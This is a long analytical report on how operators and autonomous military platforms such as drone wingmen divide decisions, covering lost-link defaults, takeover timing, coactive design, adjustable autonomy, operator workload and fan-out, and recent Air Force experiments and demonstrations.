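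Planners can handle this by giving each part of the route its own default. The Predator B's operators did a simple version of this by loading different lost-link routes for different areas. The platform then has to determine which part of the route it is on. If it can't, because the enemy is jamming its navigation, it needs a fallback default that is tolerable almost anywhere on the route. For a boat, that might mean holding its heading at low speed while its sensors scan for other vessels.

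### Takeover at combat speed

Human takeover is probably unrealistic in the fastest parts of combat. A hypothetical missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second and comes into view 12 kilometres away would arrive in 12 seconds. Drone pilots in NASA's simulations needed about 15 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, before their aircraft had begun to turn. A pilot with a hand on the stick is much quicker, but the pilot of a collaborative combat aircraft is in another aircraft and has to understand the situation from a display.

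In a US Air Force test project called Have Remy, pilots took off in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and used a tablet to hand control to AI software, which flew manoeuvres to evade simulated missiles. The pilots stood by to take over, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. This was a sound precaution in a test, because the most likely harm came from the software's own flying, and a pilot on board could feel it go wrong. The test does not show that a pilot could save the aircraft if the software failed to evade a real missile.

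The opposing view is that humans must always be able to take over, because someone has to be accountable for what a weapon does. SlashGear reports the concern that AI in combat could remove a layer of accountability. The ability to take over is also useful in practice, even if an operator is too slow to correct an evasive turn that lasts seconds. A platform that has gone off course or misidentified a group of ships may go on making the same mistake for many minutes, which gives the operator time to correct it.

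The two views conflict less if each decision has its own time limit. When less than a few seconds remain, the software has to act alone, within limits that people set beforehand in agreements about authority. With 10 or 20 seconds, an operator may be able to approve or veto an action the software has prepared, which takes much less work than deciding from scratch. A full takeover is realistic only when there is about a minute. Releasing a weapon should normally wait for a human even if waiting loses the chance to fire, because shooting down an airliner by mistake is irreversible and the crew can often find another target.

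## Dividing decisions between operator and platform

The limits people set for software before a mission have to hold when conditions change. A designer may let a CCA choose its own route because it tracks its position better than the pilot does, but that reason no longer applies when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The aircraft may still be better than the pilot at everything else. Designers therefore need to divide the work task by task instead of setting a single level of autonomy for the whole platform.

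### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) sets out a method called interdependence analysis for dividing decisions between operator and platform. Designers break the job into subtasks and list the abilities each needs, such as seeing an obstacle or judging whether a vehicle can drive over it. For each subtask, they name a team member who could perform it and others who could support that member. They then rate everyone by colour, and the colours have different meanings for the performer and the supporter.

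| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Can supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

An orange performer needs help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. Help for a green or yellow performer is optional, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson et al. thought that how teams handle optional help often separates great teams from good ones. Optional help matters in off-nominal conditions because a fault can make it necessary in seconds.

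Once the designers have chosen which kinds of help to support, they work out what each side must be able to do:

- **Observe**: see the relevant parts of the other's condition and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predict**: anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Direct**: influence the other, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Johnson et al. give the example of a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive over one. To help with that judgement, a person has to see the obstacle, know that the robot will ask before it proceeds, and have a way to change what it does next. Fong used a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

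Johnson et al. used the method in DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which remote operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through mud and debris, had it connect a hose, and had it drive a vehicle. Every command took at least half a second to get through. Their team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. Their analysis showed that no operator could help the robot keep its balance with that delay, so they put much of their effort into reliable walking software. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so they wrote no software for that. Neither the robot nor the operator could position the robot's hand reliably, so they let both try.

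The hose task also shows that controls operators rarely need can be worth keeping, even if removing them would tidy the display. In five runs, the operator gave 99 per cent of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1 per cent required control of individual joints, and without that control the team would have failed three of the five runs.

Winning a contest is weak evidence for a design method, because the teams also differed in software and operators. Engineers have kept using the method, though. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) credits it with shaping the same team's interface in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge and uses it for newer robots. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) uses the colours to find weak points. In its chart of a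 robot opening a door, red marks a function that is missing or never works, and arrows show which other functions depend on it.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) warns that more interdependence can overload an operator who has little time to decide. Johnson et al. themselves wanted designers to provide only as much information and control as the chosen kinds of help require.

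### A patrol aircraft near a boundary

Suppose a CCA is searching for ships 5 kilometres from the border of a neutral country when it loses satellite navigation. The table shows ratings for the aircraft before and after the loss, and for the help that an F-22 pilot could give afterwards. The example is invented, including its ratings and figures.

| Subtask | CCA before | CCA after | Pilot's support after |
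|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the aircraft stable | Green | Green | Red: corrections from another aircraft would arrive too late. |
| Know its position | Green | Yellow: the inertial estimate slowly drifts. | Yellow: the F-22's radar can supply a position fix. |
| Stay out of neutral airspace | Green | Orange: it can do this only while the position error is small. | Orange: the pilot can send a fix or order a withdrawal. |
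| Identify ships | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow: the pilot can check doubtful images. |
| Judge whether the search is worth the risk | Orange | Orange | Orange: the pilot knows the wider mission. |

The loss changes only two rows. A pilot who took over the whole aircraft would take on work the software still does well and have less attention for the border. It is better for the pilot to help only with the position.

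That help has requirements in both directions.

| | What the pilot needs | What the CCA needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | When navigation failed, and how wrong the position may be now | The pilot's fix, with its accuracy |
| Predict | When the aircraft will turn away if nobody intervenes | How long to wait for an answer before acting |
| Direct | A way to send a fix or order a withdrawal | A warning that gets the pilot's attention |

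The display should therefore draw the aircraft's position as a circle that grows with the possible error. A sharp symbol would look exact when the position no longer is. The moment for turning away follows from a short calculation:

time before turning away = (distance to border − distance needed to turn − position error at the start) ÷ growth of the error per minute

Suppose the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) needs 3 kilometres to turn and can continue until its position error reaches 2 kilometres. If the error starts at 0.2 kilometres and grows by 0.1 kilometres a minute, the CCA can continue for 18 minutes. A new fix accurate to 0.2 kilometres restores the full 18 minutes, but one accurate only to 1 kilometre gives 10 minutes.

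Less time remains if the enemy sent a false signal instead of jamming the true one. If the run-time monitor took 15 minutes to detect the false signal, the inertial error was growing all that time, so at most 3 minutes remain, and fewer if the signal has already drawn the aircraft towards the border. The clock should start at the last position that an independent source confirmed, not at the alert.

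The same jamming may also affect the F-22. Its radar can still measure where the CCA is relative to itself, but if the F-22's own position is wrong, the position it calculates for the CCA will be wrong too. The yellow rating for the pilot's help is then too generous. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) criticises coactive design for leaving out robustness and security, an omission that would hide this kind of problem. Designers can partly fix the method by repeating the ratings for each serious fault or attack and checking which abilities would fail together.

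### Agreements fixed before the mission

The ratings show what each team member can do. The team also needs to agree on who has the authority to do it, because two members who can both turn the aircraft may choose opposite directions. An agreement for the patrol might look like this.

| Condition | What the CCA does | What the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and inertial positions agree | Chooses its own route within the patrol area | Where and when to search |
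| Satellite position lost, time remaining | Flies parallel to the border, shows the time left and requests a fix | Whether to send a fix, withdraw or let it continue |
| Time has run out | Turns away by compass and reports the turn | Where it goes next, but not towards the border without a fix |
| Link also lost | Turns away at once | Nothing until the link returns |

In all four conditions, the pilot keeps control of weapon release. The limit in the third row applies to the pilot as well as the machine. Some commanders would object, since crossing the border might be less dangerous than facing a missile. Allowing a deliberate override with a second confirmation would address most of that objection.

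An agreement with a separate rule for every situation quickly gets long. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link works, produce 32 combinations, too many for a pilot to remember under fire. A short list of rules in order of priority is easier to remember. If "stay out of neutral airspace" always outranks "continue the search", the pilot can predict what the aircraft will do even in combinations that nobody wrote down.

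Armed forces already make agreements of this sort with people. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to machines. The four functions they describe are establishing intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. They argue that the more familiar idea of "meaningful human control" rests on the assumption that machines have little autonomy, and that it leads people to micromanage them.

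Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Software is weakest at this, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. The Gettysburg was free to act unless a superior forbade it, and that freedom did harm once the ship's identification equipment had become unreliable. An agreement with a machine should therefore name the equipment each freedom depends on and withdraw the freedom when that equipment fails.

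The best-tested agreement of this kind is automatic ground-collision avoidance, which covers one precisely defined danger. Hepworth and colleagues support their much broader proposal with a fictional vignette, not an experiment.

Another kind of agreement specifies when a person must approve a plan. In *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022), the operator of a walking robot sets a goal, and software plans a path and then the individual footsteps. After each stage, the operator can preview the plan and approve or reject it. If the operator rejects it, the software plans again. This works for a robot that can stand still while it waits, but an aircraft keeps moving, so its checkpoints need a deadline and a default action in case the operator doesn't respond in time.

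### Autonomy that changes during the mission

A fixed agreement covers only conditions that somebody foresaw. Adjustable autonomy is meant to be more flexible. The system raises or lowers the platform's authority during the mission as conditions change.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* gives a recent mathematical version. Its model tracks six quantities, including the operator's trust, the operator's workload and shared awareness, which is how closely the two sides agree about the situation. With the weights chosen for its example, the machine's authority changes at this rate:

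change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × environmental uncertainty

The example starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, which the paper describes as elevated. The result is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18, so the machine gains authority even though conditions are already uncertain. Uncertainty does little to limit the machine's authority until trust drops, because it would have to exceed 1.07, about three times the elevated value, before authority began to fall from that starting point.

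This is a serious flaw in off-nominal conditions, because an operator who trusts the platform too much would keep its authority high when it should fall. Designers could correct this by basing that authority on the platform's tested reliability in the current conditions instead of on the operator's trust.

The model's treatment of workload is also doubtful. When the operator's workload passes a safety threshold, the model reduces both the machine's authority and the rate of new tasks. Fewer tasks would help, but reducing the machine's authority normally means more manual work for an operator who is already overloaded. The workload equation obscures this problem because it treats a larger share of manual work as lowering the load. In the patrol example, an aircraft that turned away from the border by itself would help an overloaded pilot more.

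The paper tested the model only in simulation, on one invented case. A human planner and an AI system had an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on an air-defence network would do too much harm to civilians, given that it might cut off a hospital's data links. For the first 30 minutes, trust and authority rose and the balance of military advantage over harm stayed slightly positive. Then trust collapsed, authority fell with it, and the balance turned negative. It was positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon the attack. The model's designers had written these reactions into its equations, but the paper still takes their match with military doctrine as a sign that the model works.

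The paper cites at least one related experiment with human participants, a 2025 study by van den Bosch and colleagues in which people worked with a robot on simulated search and rescue. Structured exercises in learning from each other improved people's understanding of the robot, but this did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

Adjustable autonomy also makes it harder to know who is in charge. In a hypothetical system where authority changes whenever uncertainty crosses 0.5, control may pass back and forth every few seconds if uncertainty wavers between 0.48 and 0.52. Two thresholds would help, with the platform losing authority above 0.6 and becoming eligible to regain it only below 0.4. It would be safer still if the platform gave up authority automatically but regained it only when the operator agreed. The operator would then have only one kind of change to watch for, but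 the platform would sometimes do less than it could.

### What the platform should show

However decisions are divided, the operator has to judge the platform's proposals. Jessie Chen and colleagues, working for the US Army, proposed a model of agent transparency that sorts the information needed for this into three levels. For the patrol aircraft, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What the display shows | Invented example |
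|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the platform is doing and intends to do | "Turning away from border, new heading 210." |
| 2 | Its reasons | "No satellite position for 18 minutes. Position error up to 2 km." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Clear of border in 20 seconds. Search area out of view." |

The levels follow a common account of situation awareness, in which people perceive something, understand it and project what will happen next. They cover most of what Johnson et al. call observing and predicting, but not directing, so a display could satisfy all three levels and still give the pilot no way to stop the turn.

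To find out whether such a display works, researchers need two separate measures:

correct acceptance rate = good proposals accepted ÷ all good proposals

correct rejection rate = bad proposals rejected ÷ all bad proposals

A test of overall accuracy in normal conditions can favour a display that leads to worse decisions when conditions are off-nominal. In an invented example, a pilot using a plain display accepts 80 per cent of good proposals and rejects 60 per cent of bad ones. A more persuasive display changes these rates to 95 and 20 per cent. If 80 of 100 proposals are good, the pilot judges 76 correctly with the plain display and 80 with the persuasive one. If jamming makes half of the proposals bad, the pilot judges 70 correctly with the plain display and about 58 with the persuasive one.

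Each added line of text also increases the pilot's workload and response time. When time is short, the first and third levels are probably the most useful, since the pilot mainly needs to know what the aircraft is about to do and whether the result is tolerable. The pilot can read the reasons later, on a second page, unless he or she is about to reject the proposal.

### Whether the team beats its better member

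A joint decision process is worthwhile only if it does something that neither side does as well alone. On average, it does not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each team with whichever of its members did better alone, using a standardised difference known as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

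g = (team's average score − better member's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

On average, teams of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score 2.3 points below its better member. The same teams did much better than the humans alone, with a g of 0.64.

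When the human was better alone, the human-AI team outperformed both members (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI.

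With a military platform, whether the human or the machine makes better decisions can change during a flight. The CCA in the earlier example identifies 95 per cent of ships correctly in clear air, 50 per cent in haze and 90.5 per cent overall, with a tenth of the ships in haze. Suppose a pilot looking at the same images manages 85, 70 and 83.5 per cent (invented figures). If the CCA decided in clear air and the pilot in haze, they would identify 92.5 per cent correctly. That is a gain over the CCA alone of 2 percentage points overall and 20 in haze, but it depends on a person or system recognising the haze.

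Few researchers have tested such a division. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be positive or negative.

The analysis left out tasks that a human or an AI could not do alone, including much of what an F-22 and a CCA do together. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including a human may be worthwhile, even if that lowers the average, when it prevents rare but very harmful errors. Shooting down an airliner is such an error. Although the finding is a good reason not to add a human check by habit, it is weak evidence against human authority over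 weapons.

Even with more capable AI, human-AI teams still do worse on average than their better member alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI only, with almost entirely different studies. The average effect of teaming, relative to the better member alone, was −0.35 across 171 results and −0.20 without the outliers. Teams that divided the labour did better than those that did not, which supports planning the division, but the comparison was exploratory and other features of those experiments may explain the difference. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked this work themselves on only 30 papers at each stage.

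The two analyses disagree somewhat about explanations, the second level of the transparency model. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over humans working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a plausible reason for the mixed results. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included any feedback to participants on whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice.

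Where people got both explanations and feedback, the average g was 0.30, though the interval included zero. Where they got explanations without feedback, it was −0.31. An explanation may make wrong advice more convincing to people who never learn that it was wrong. None of the experiments compared groups with and without feedback, so this remains a correlation. But it should worry designers of pilot displays, because a pilot may never find out whether the CCA identified the ship in the haze correctly.

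### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run its own comparisons of people and software in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. They concern battle management, or deciding which aircraft and weapons go where, rather than controlling a single platform. The approach resembles interdependence analysis. According to DefenseScoop, a model divides command into 52 specific choices, and each experiment covers one part of it.

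| Event | Decision | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable | Average decision time fell to a seventh. |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Which weapon suits a target | Software answered in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options as people and similar accuracy. |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Which course of action to take | The best software took under a minute, with 97 per cent of its plans viable; people took about 19 minutes, with 48 per cent viable. |

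Sources differ on when the three events took place. Official photographs show them under way on 8 April, 29 July and 24 September 2025. Aerospace America, which reported the sevenfold gain in speed, dates the first to June, and SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates the second to September and the third to December.

The results are impressive, particularly since companies built the DASH 2 software in two weeks. But the figures of 97 and 48 per cent in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) compare the best software with typical human performance, and they do not measure how well people and machines did together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a good starting point.

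It is also unclear who judged the answers. In DASH 2, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Henley's account of DASH 3 does not identify who judged a plan viable or by what standard. All the figures come from the service developing the tools.

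When software produces more plans than a commander can review, it becomes less clear who is deciding. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who took 5 seconds over each would need 25 minutes for a single problem, so the software has to sort them first. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the work, told SIGNAL Media that this is the difference between a human "in the loop", who helps to create the decision, and a human "on the loop", who receives recommendations the computer has already prioritised. The Air Force says that a human will always make the final decision. But if a commander sees only the top three of 300 plans, the software has rejected the other 297, and a mistake in its ranking may go unnoticed.

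Off-nominal conditions played a small part. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, although SIGNAL Media describes it as a key one. He also reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. None of these accounts describes a trial in which an enemy corrupted the data or the organisers planted a bad plan to see whether a crew would catch it. The Air Force planned three more events from May 2026, and organisers could easily add a planted error to any of them.

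## Supervising several platforms at once

Every decision that pilots can safely leave to software frees some of their attention, and armed forces plan to use that attention by having each pilot supervise several drones. The number of drones a pilot can comfortably manage on a quiet patrol can become too many within seconds when something goes wrong.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a platform performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard. Together they give the fan-out, an estimate of how many similar platforms one person can keep working:

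fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of platforms that can run by themselves while the operator helps another, and the 1 represents the platform the operator is helping.

Suppose a CCA in clear air can search for 90 seconds between instructions, and each instruction takes the pilot 15 seconds. The fan-out is 90 ÷ 15 + 1, or 7. Under jamming, the same aircraft needs help after 20 seconds, and helping it takes 40. The fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 40 + 1, or 1.5. The pilot could manage one aircraft with a third of the time left over, but not two. (All figures in the worked examples from here to the end of the section are invented.)

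In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich expected neglect time to shrink as a task gets more complex. For example, a robot that stops at obstacles stops sooner where there are more of them. They also pointed out that designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down, which may improve its fan-out without getting more work done.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts: finding the robot that needs help, recalling its situation, working out what to do, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part. When a drone develops an unfamiliar fault, the fault mainly lengthens the other three parts, so a quicker touchscreen would save little time.

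Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run alone, which overestimated it. Users stepped in earlier because they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robots to solve small problems. A wary pilot may likewise leave a drone alone for much less time than its makers expect.

An operator working at the full fan-out has no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the pilot in the example could manage four aircraft in clear air, since 70 per cent of 7 is 4.9, and barely one under jamming.

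### Waiting time

A platform in trouble may also have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added both delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each CCA in clear air waits an average of 30 seconds for the pilot, the fan-out drops from 7 to 3 (90 ÷ 45 + 1).

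Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation in which 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. On average, the operators took 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited 35.0 seconds while the operator finished with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not realised that anything was wrong.

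The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures do not predict delays in a real mission, but the proportions are more useful. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all delay in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Software that put the pilot's tasks in order would do little to reduce this delay, because the pilot was mostly unaware of the task.

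Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest cut came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are tentative.

### When every platform needs help at once

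The fan-out formula assumes that platforms need help at different times. Jamming can affect all of them in the same second, and then the last one has a long wait:

wait for the last platform = (number of platforms − 1) × interaction time

Suppose four CCAs lose satellite navigation together, each needs 40 seconds of the pilot's time, and each will drift across a border after 90 seconds. If the pilot handles them one at a time, the last aircraft waits 120 seconds before the pilot starts on it. The table compares three ways for the pilot to respond.

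| Response | Pilot finishes after | Aircraft helped within 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each aircraft as a new problem, at 40 seconds each | 160 seconds | 2 |
| Applies the first diagnosis to the others, at 15 seconds each | 85 seconds | 4 |
| Sends one order to the whole group | 45 seconds | 4 |

The two faster responses depend on all four aircraft having the same problem. If an enemy is jamming three of them and sending the fourth a false position, the first diagnosis is wrong for the fourth. Safe defaults protect better because each aircraft can turn away before its own deadline without waiting for the pilot. Planners would have to give the aircraft different heights or headings, because four simultaneous turns could otherwise cause a collision.

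Even with help, the pilot may get only brief relief. If each aircraft needs attention again after 20 seconds, the first will need it at 60 seconds, while the pilot is still working on the second.

Demands on an operator can also rise suddenly when platforms are added, as when a pilot takes over the drones of a colleague who has been shot down. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested changes in the number of drones online with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, reported the colour of the one that vanished, and rated their workload. Changes of two drones barely affected accuracy, but workload tended to stay high after a decrease. A sudden increase of eight or more reduced accuracy, and participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting.

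Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually where possible. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. The paper reports no significance tests, and the participants only watched and had no drone to rescue. Software could also detect a missing drone for them.

### A field test with more than 100 vehicles

The best field evidence comes from the final exercise of DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two "swarm commanders", who mostly took turns directing small drones and ground robots around a mock town through a virtual-reality headset. Some swarms had more than 100 vehicles, including simulated ones.

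An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. Many blocked one another's paths. The commander usually left the vehicles to clear such blockages themselves but stepped in early that day to get the swarm moving. During those 35 minutes, 16.2 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7 per cent for the rest of the session.

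The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when hardly anything was flying. The radio network that linked all the vehicles kept failing. The team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, but the commander still had trouble issuing orders. Later in the session, older drones began falling from the sky, probably because of high wind, while colleagues pressed the commander to recall them. The number of vehicles was a poor guide to workload, because one fault in shared equipment could overload the commander even when few vehicles were in use.

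*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Operators' heart rate and skin conductance rose when something they needed was unavailable and they had to send robots to find an alternative. Both measures stayed fairly steady during tasks that the robots could start immediately with little help.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a firm yes. The commanders completed missions in difficult conditions, but both had been on the project since 2017, and other team members handled batteries, safety and many of the messages. The headset also kept the researchers from measuring visual workload, so they used values from a model. The vehicles cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each, so the team could afford to lose a few, whereas a pilot with four CCAs would lose a quarter of the force in one crash.

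### Delegation by named plays

The OFFSET commanders could direct so many vehicles because they gave most orders to groups. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a play and makes small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football. A play is a named plan with a few details left open, such as the place to search. Miller, Funk and colleagues had proposed this approach two decades earlier in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002).

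IMPACT, for example, is a control system for air, ground and sea vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes how an operator might call a play for air surveillance of a building. Software then recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and other factors, and an algorithm helps plan the task.

Plays shorten interaction time because one order can direct several platforms. If a pilot needs 15 seconds to instruct each of four CCAs, instructing them all takes a minute. A play that directs all four and takes 20 seconds to call would reduce the total to 20 seconds, or 5 seconds per aircraft.

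Plays have some experimental support. In experiments published in 2005, people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, and a play-calling interface increased their success rate and shortened the games in some conditions. Fern, Draper and colleagues also tested plays as a remedy for the higher workload and poorer situation awareness of operators who manage several drones alone (*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, 2018).

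Plays help less when platforms develop different problems. A play called "withdraw south" could rescue four jammed aircraft, but if one is damaged, another is short of fuel and a third has lost its link, the pilot has to deal with each separately. Something similar happened at Fort Campbell, where the software could not be trusted to choose the vehicles for a play because it mixed real and simulated ones. One commander had to keep specifying orders by hand and reported feeling "red lined". Planners should therefore write plays for common failures as well as for attacks, and should not set the number of drones per pilot by assuming that plays will always work.

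### Automation that adapts to workload

Another approach is to measure the operator's workload and, when it gets too high, give some of the work to software or another person. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) describes a system that moves work between operators based on data from body sensors, a camera and the operators' own ratings. Its test tasks ran in sets of 100 seconds, which is too short to show how the system would behave over a long patrol.

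The measured benefits of adaptive ground stations are small so far. In one experiment, 30 volunteers ran reconnaissance and strike missions with several drones. They completed 97.3 per cent of the missions with a ground station that responded to their gaze and to the state of the drones, and 95.4 per cent with a conventional one. The adaptive station had four extra functions, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

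A system that waits for signs of overload may also act too late. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) therefore tries to forecast workload from wearable sensors. Its 64 participants each spent 52.5 minutes moving between light, normal and excessive workloads. The workload values treated as correct came from a model of the tasks, so a forecast could match them and still be wrong about a particular person.

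Stress can also inflate workload estimates based on body sensors. At Fort Campbell, the algorithm sometimes estimated a high physical workload for a commander who was exerting little effort, apparently because stress had raised the commander's heart and breathing rates. If a system responded to a pilot's stress by taking over the drones, the already stressed pilot would also have to work out what the system now controlled. Holding back routine messages would be a safer first response.

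Even good advice about workload takes attention. One version of the software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to spread out the work. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed problems with the drones, and queues built up.

### Drone wingmen and the demonstrations of 2026

Past proposals for the number of CCAs per crewed fighter range from three to eight, according to Trevithick. Fighter pilots can't give all their attention to drones, so the fan-out has to be much higher than the number of aircraft:

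number of aircraft = share of the pilot's time available for drones × fan-out

If a pilot can spare a fifth of their time for supervision and each interaction takes 15 seconds, three aircraft require a fan-out of 15, which means a neglect time of three and a half minutes. Eight aircraft require a fan-out of 40 and a neglect time of nearly ten minutes. A CCA might go that long without attention on a routine patrol, but is much less likely to under jamming.

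The 2026 demonstrations did not come close to testing this. The table lists them by the month they took place or the month the press reported them.

| Month | Who gave the orders | Drones | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Navy F-35 pilots in a simulator | Several CCAs at once | Combat and missile strikes |
| February | An F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Patrols, route changes and simulated threats |
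| February | An operator on the ground | One YFQ-42A | A four-hour mission |
| June | An F-35 pilot in a parked aircraft | One MQ-20 | Tactical commands during a 3.5-hour flight |
| October | An F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

The live flights showed that a pilot's orders can reach a drone and that its software can carry them out. *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (AviationPros, 2026) and *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) relay company accounts of the February flights, and Airforce Technology relays company accounts of the F-35 test. Neither these reports nor published accounts of the October flight mention a planned failure, jamming or a measurement of the operator's workload. With only one drone, the flights couldn't show how a pilot handles two that need help at the same time.

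The simulator exercise came closer to the real problem, since the pilots controlled several CCAs at once and fought alongside them (Fletcher, 2026, *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*). Instructors can safely make all the drones fail together in a simulator, but the article does not report whether they did, how many drones each pilot had or how well the pilots coped.

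Tablets may add to a pilot's workload. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president has admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. The article presents the Bashi interface used in February as a replacement for the tablet, although Airforce Technology describes Bashi as a tablet.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned more bluntly at a conference in December 2026 that cognitive load was already "literally overwhelming" operators. He said the Air Force could drown people in data once it had connected everything. He wanted decisions about CCAs to be as intuitive as using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate.

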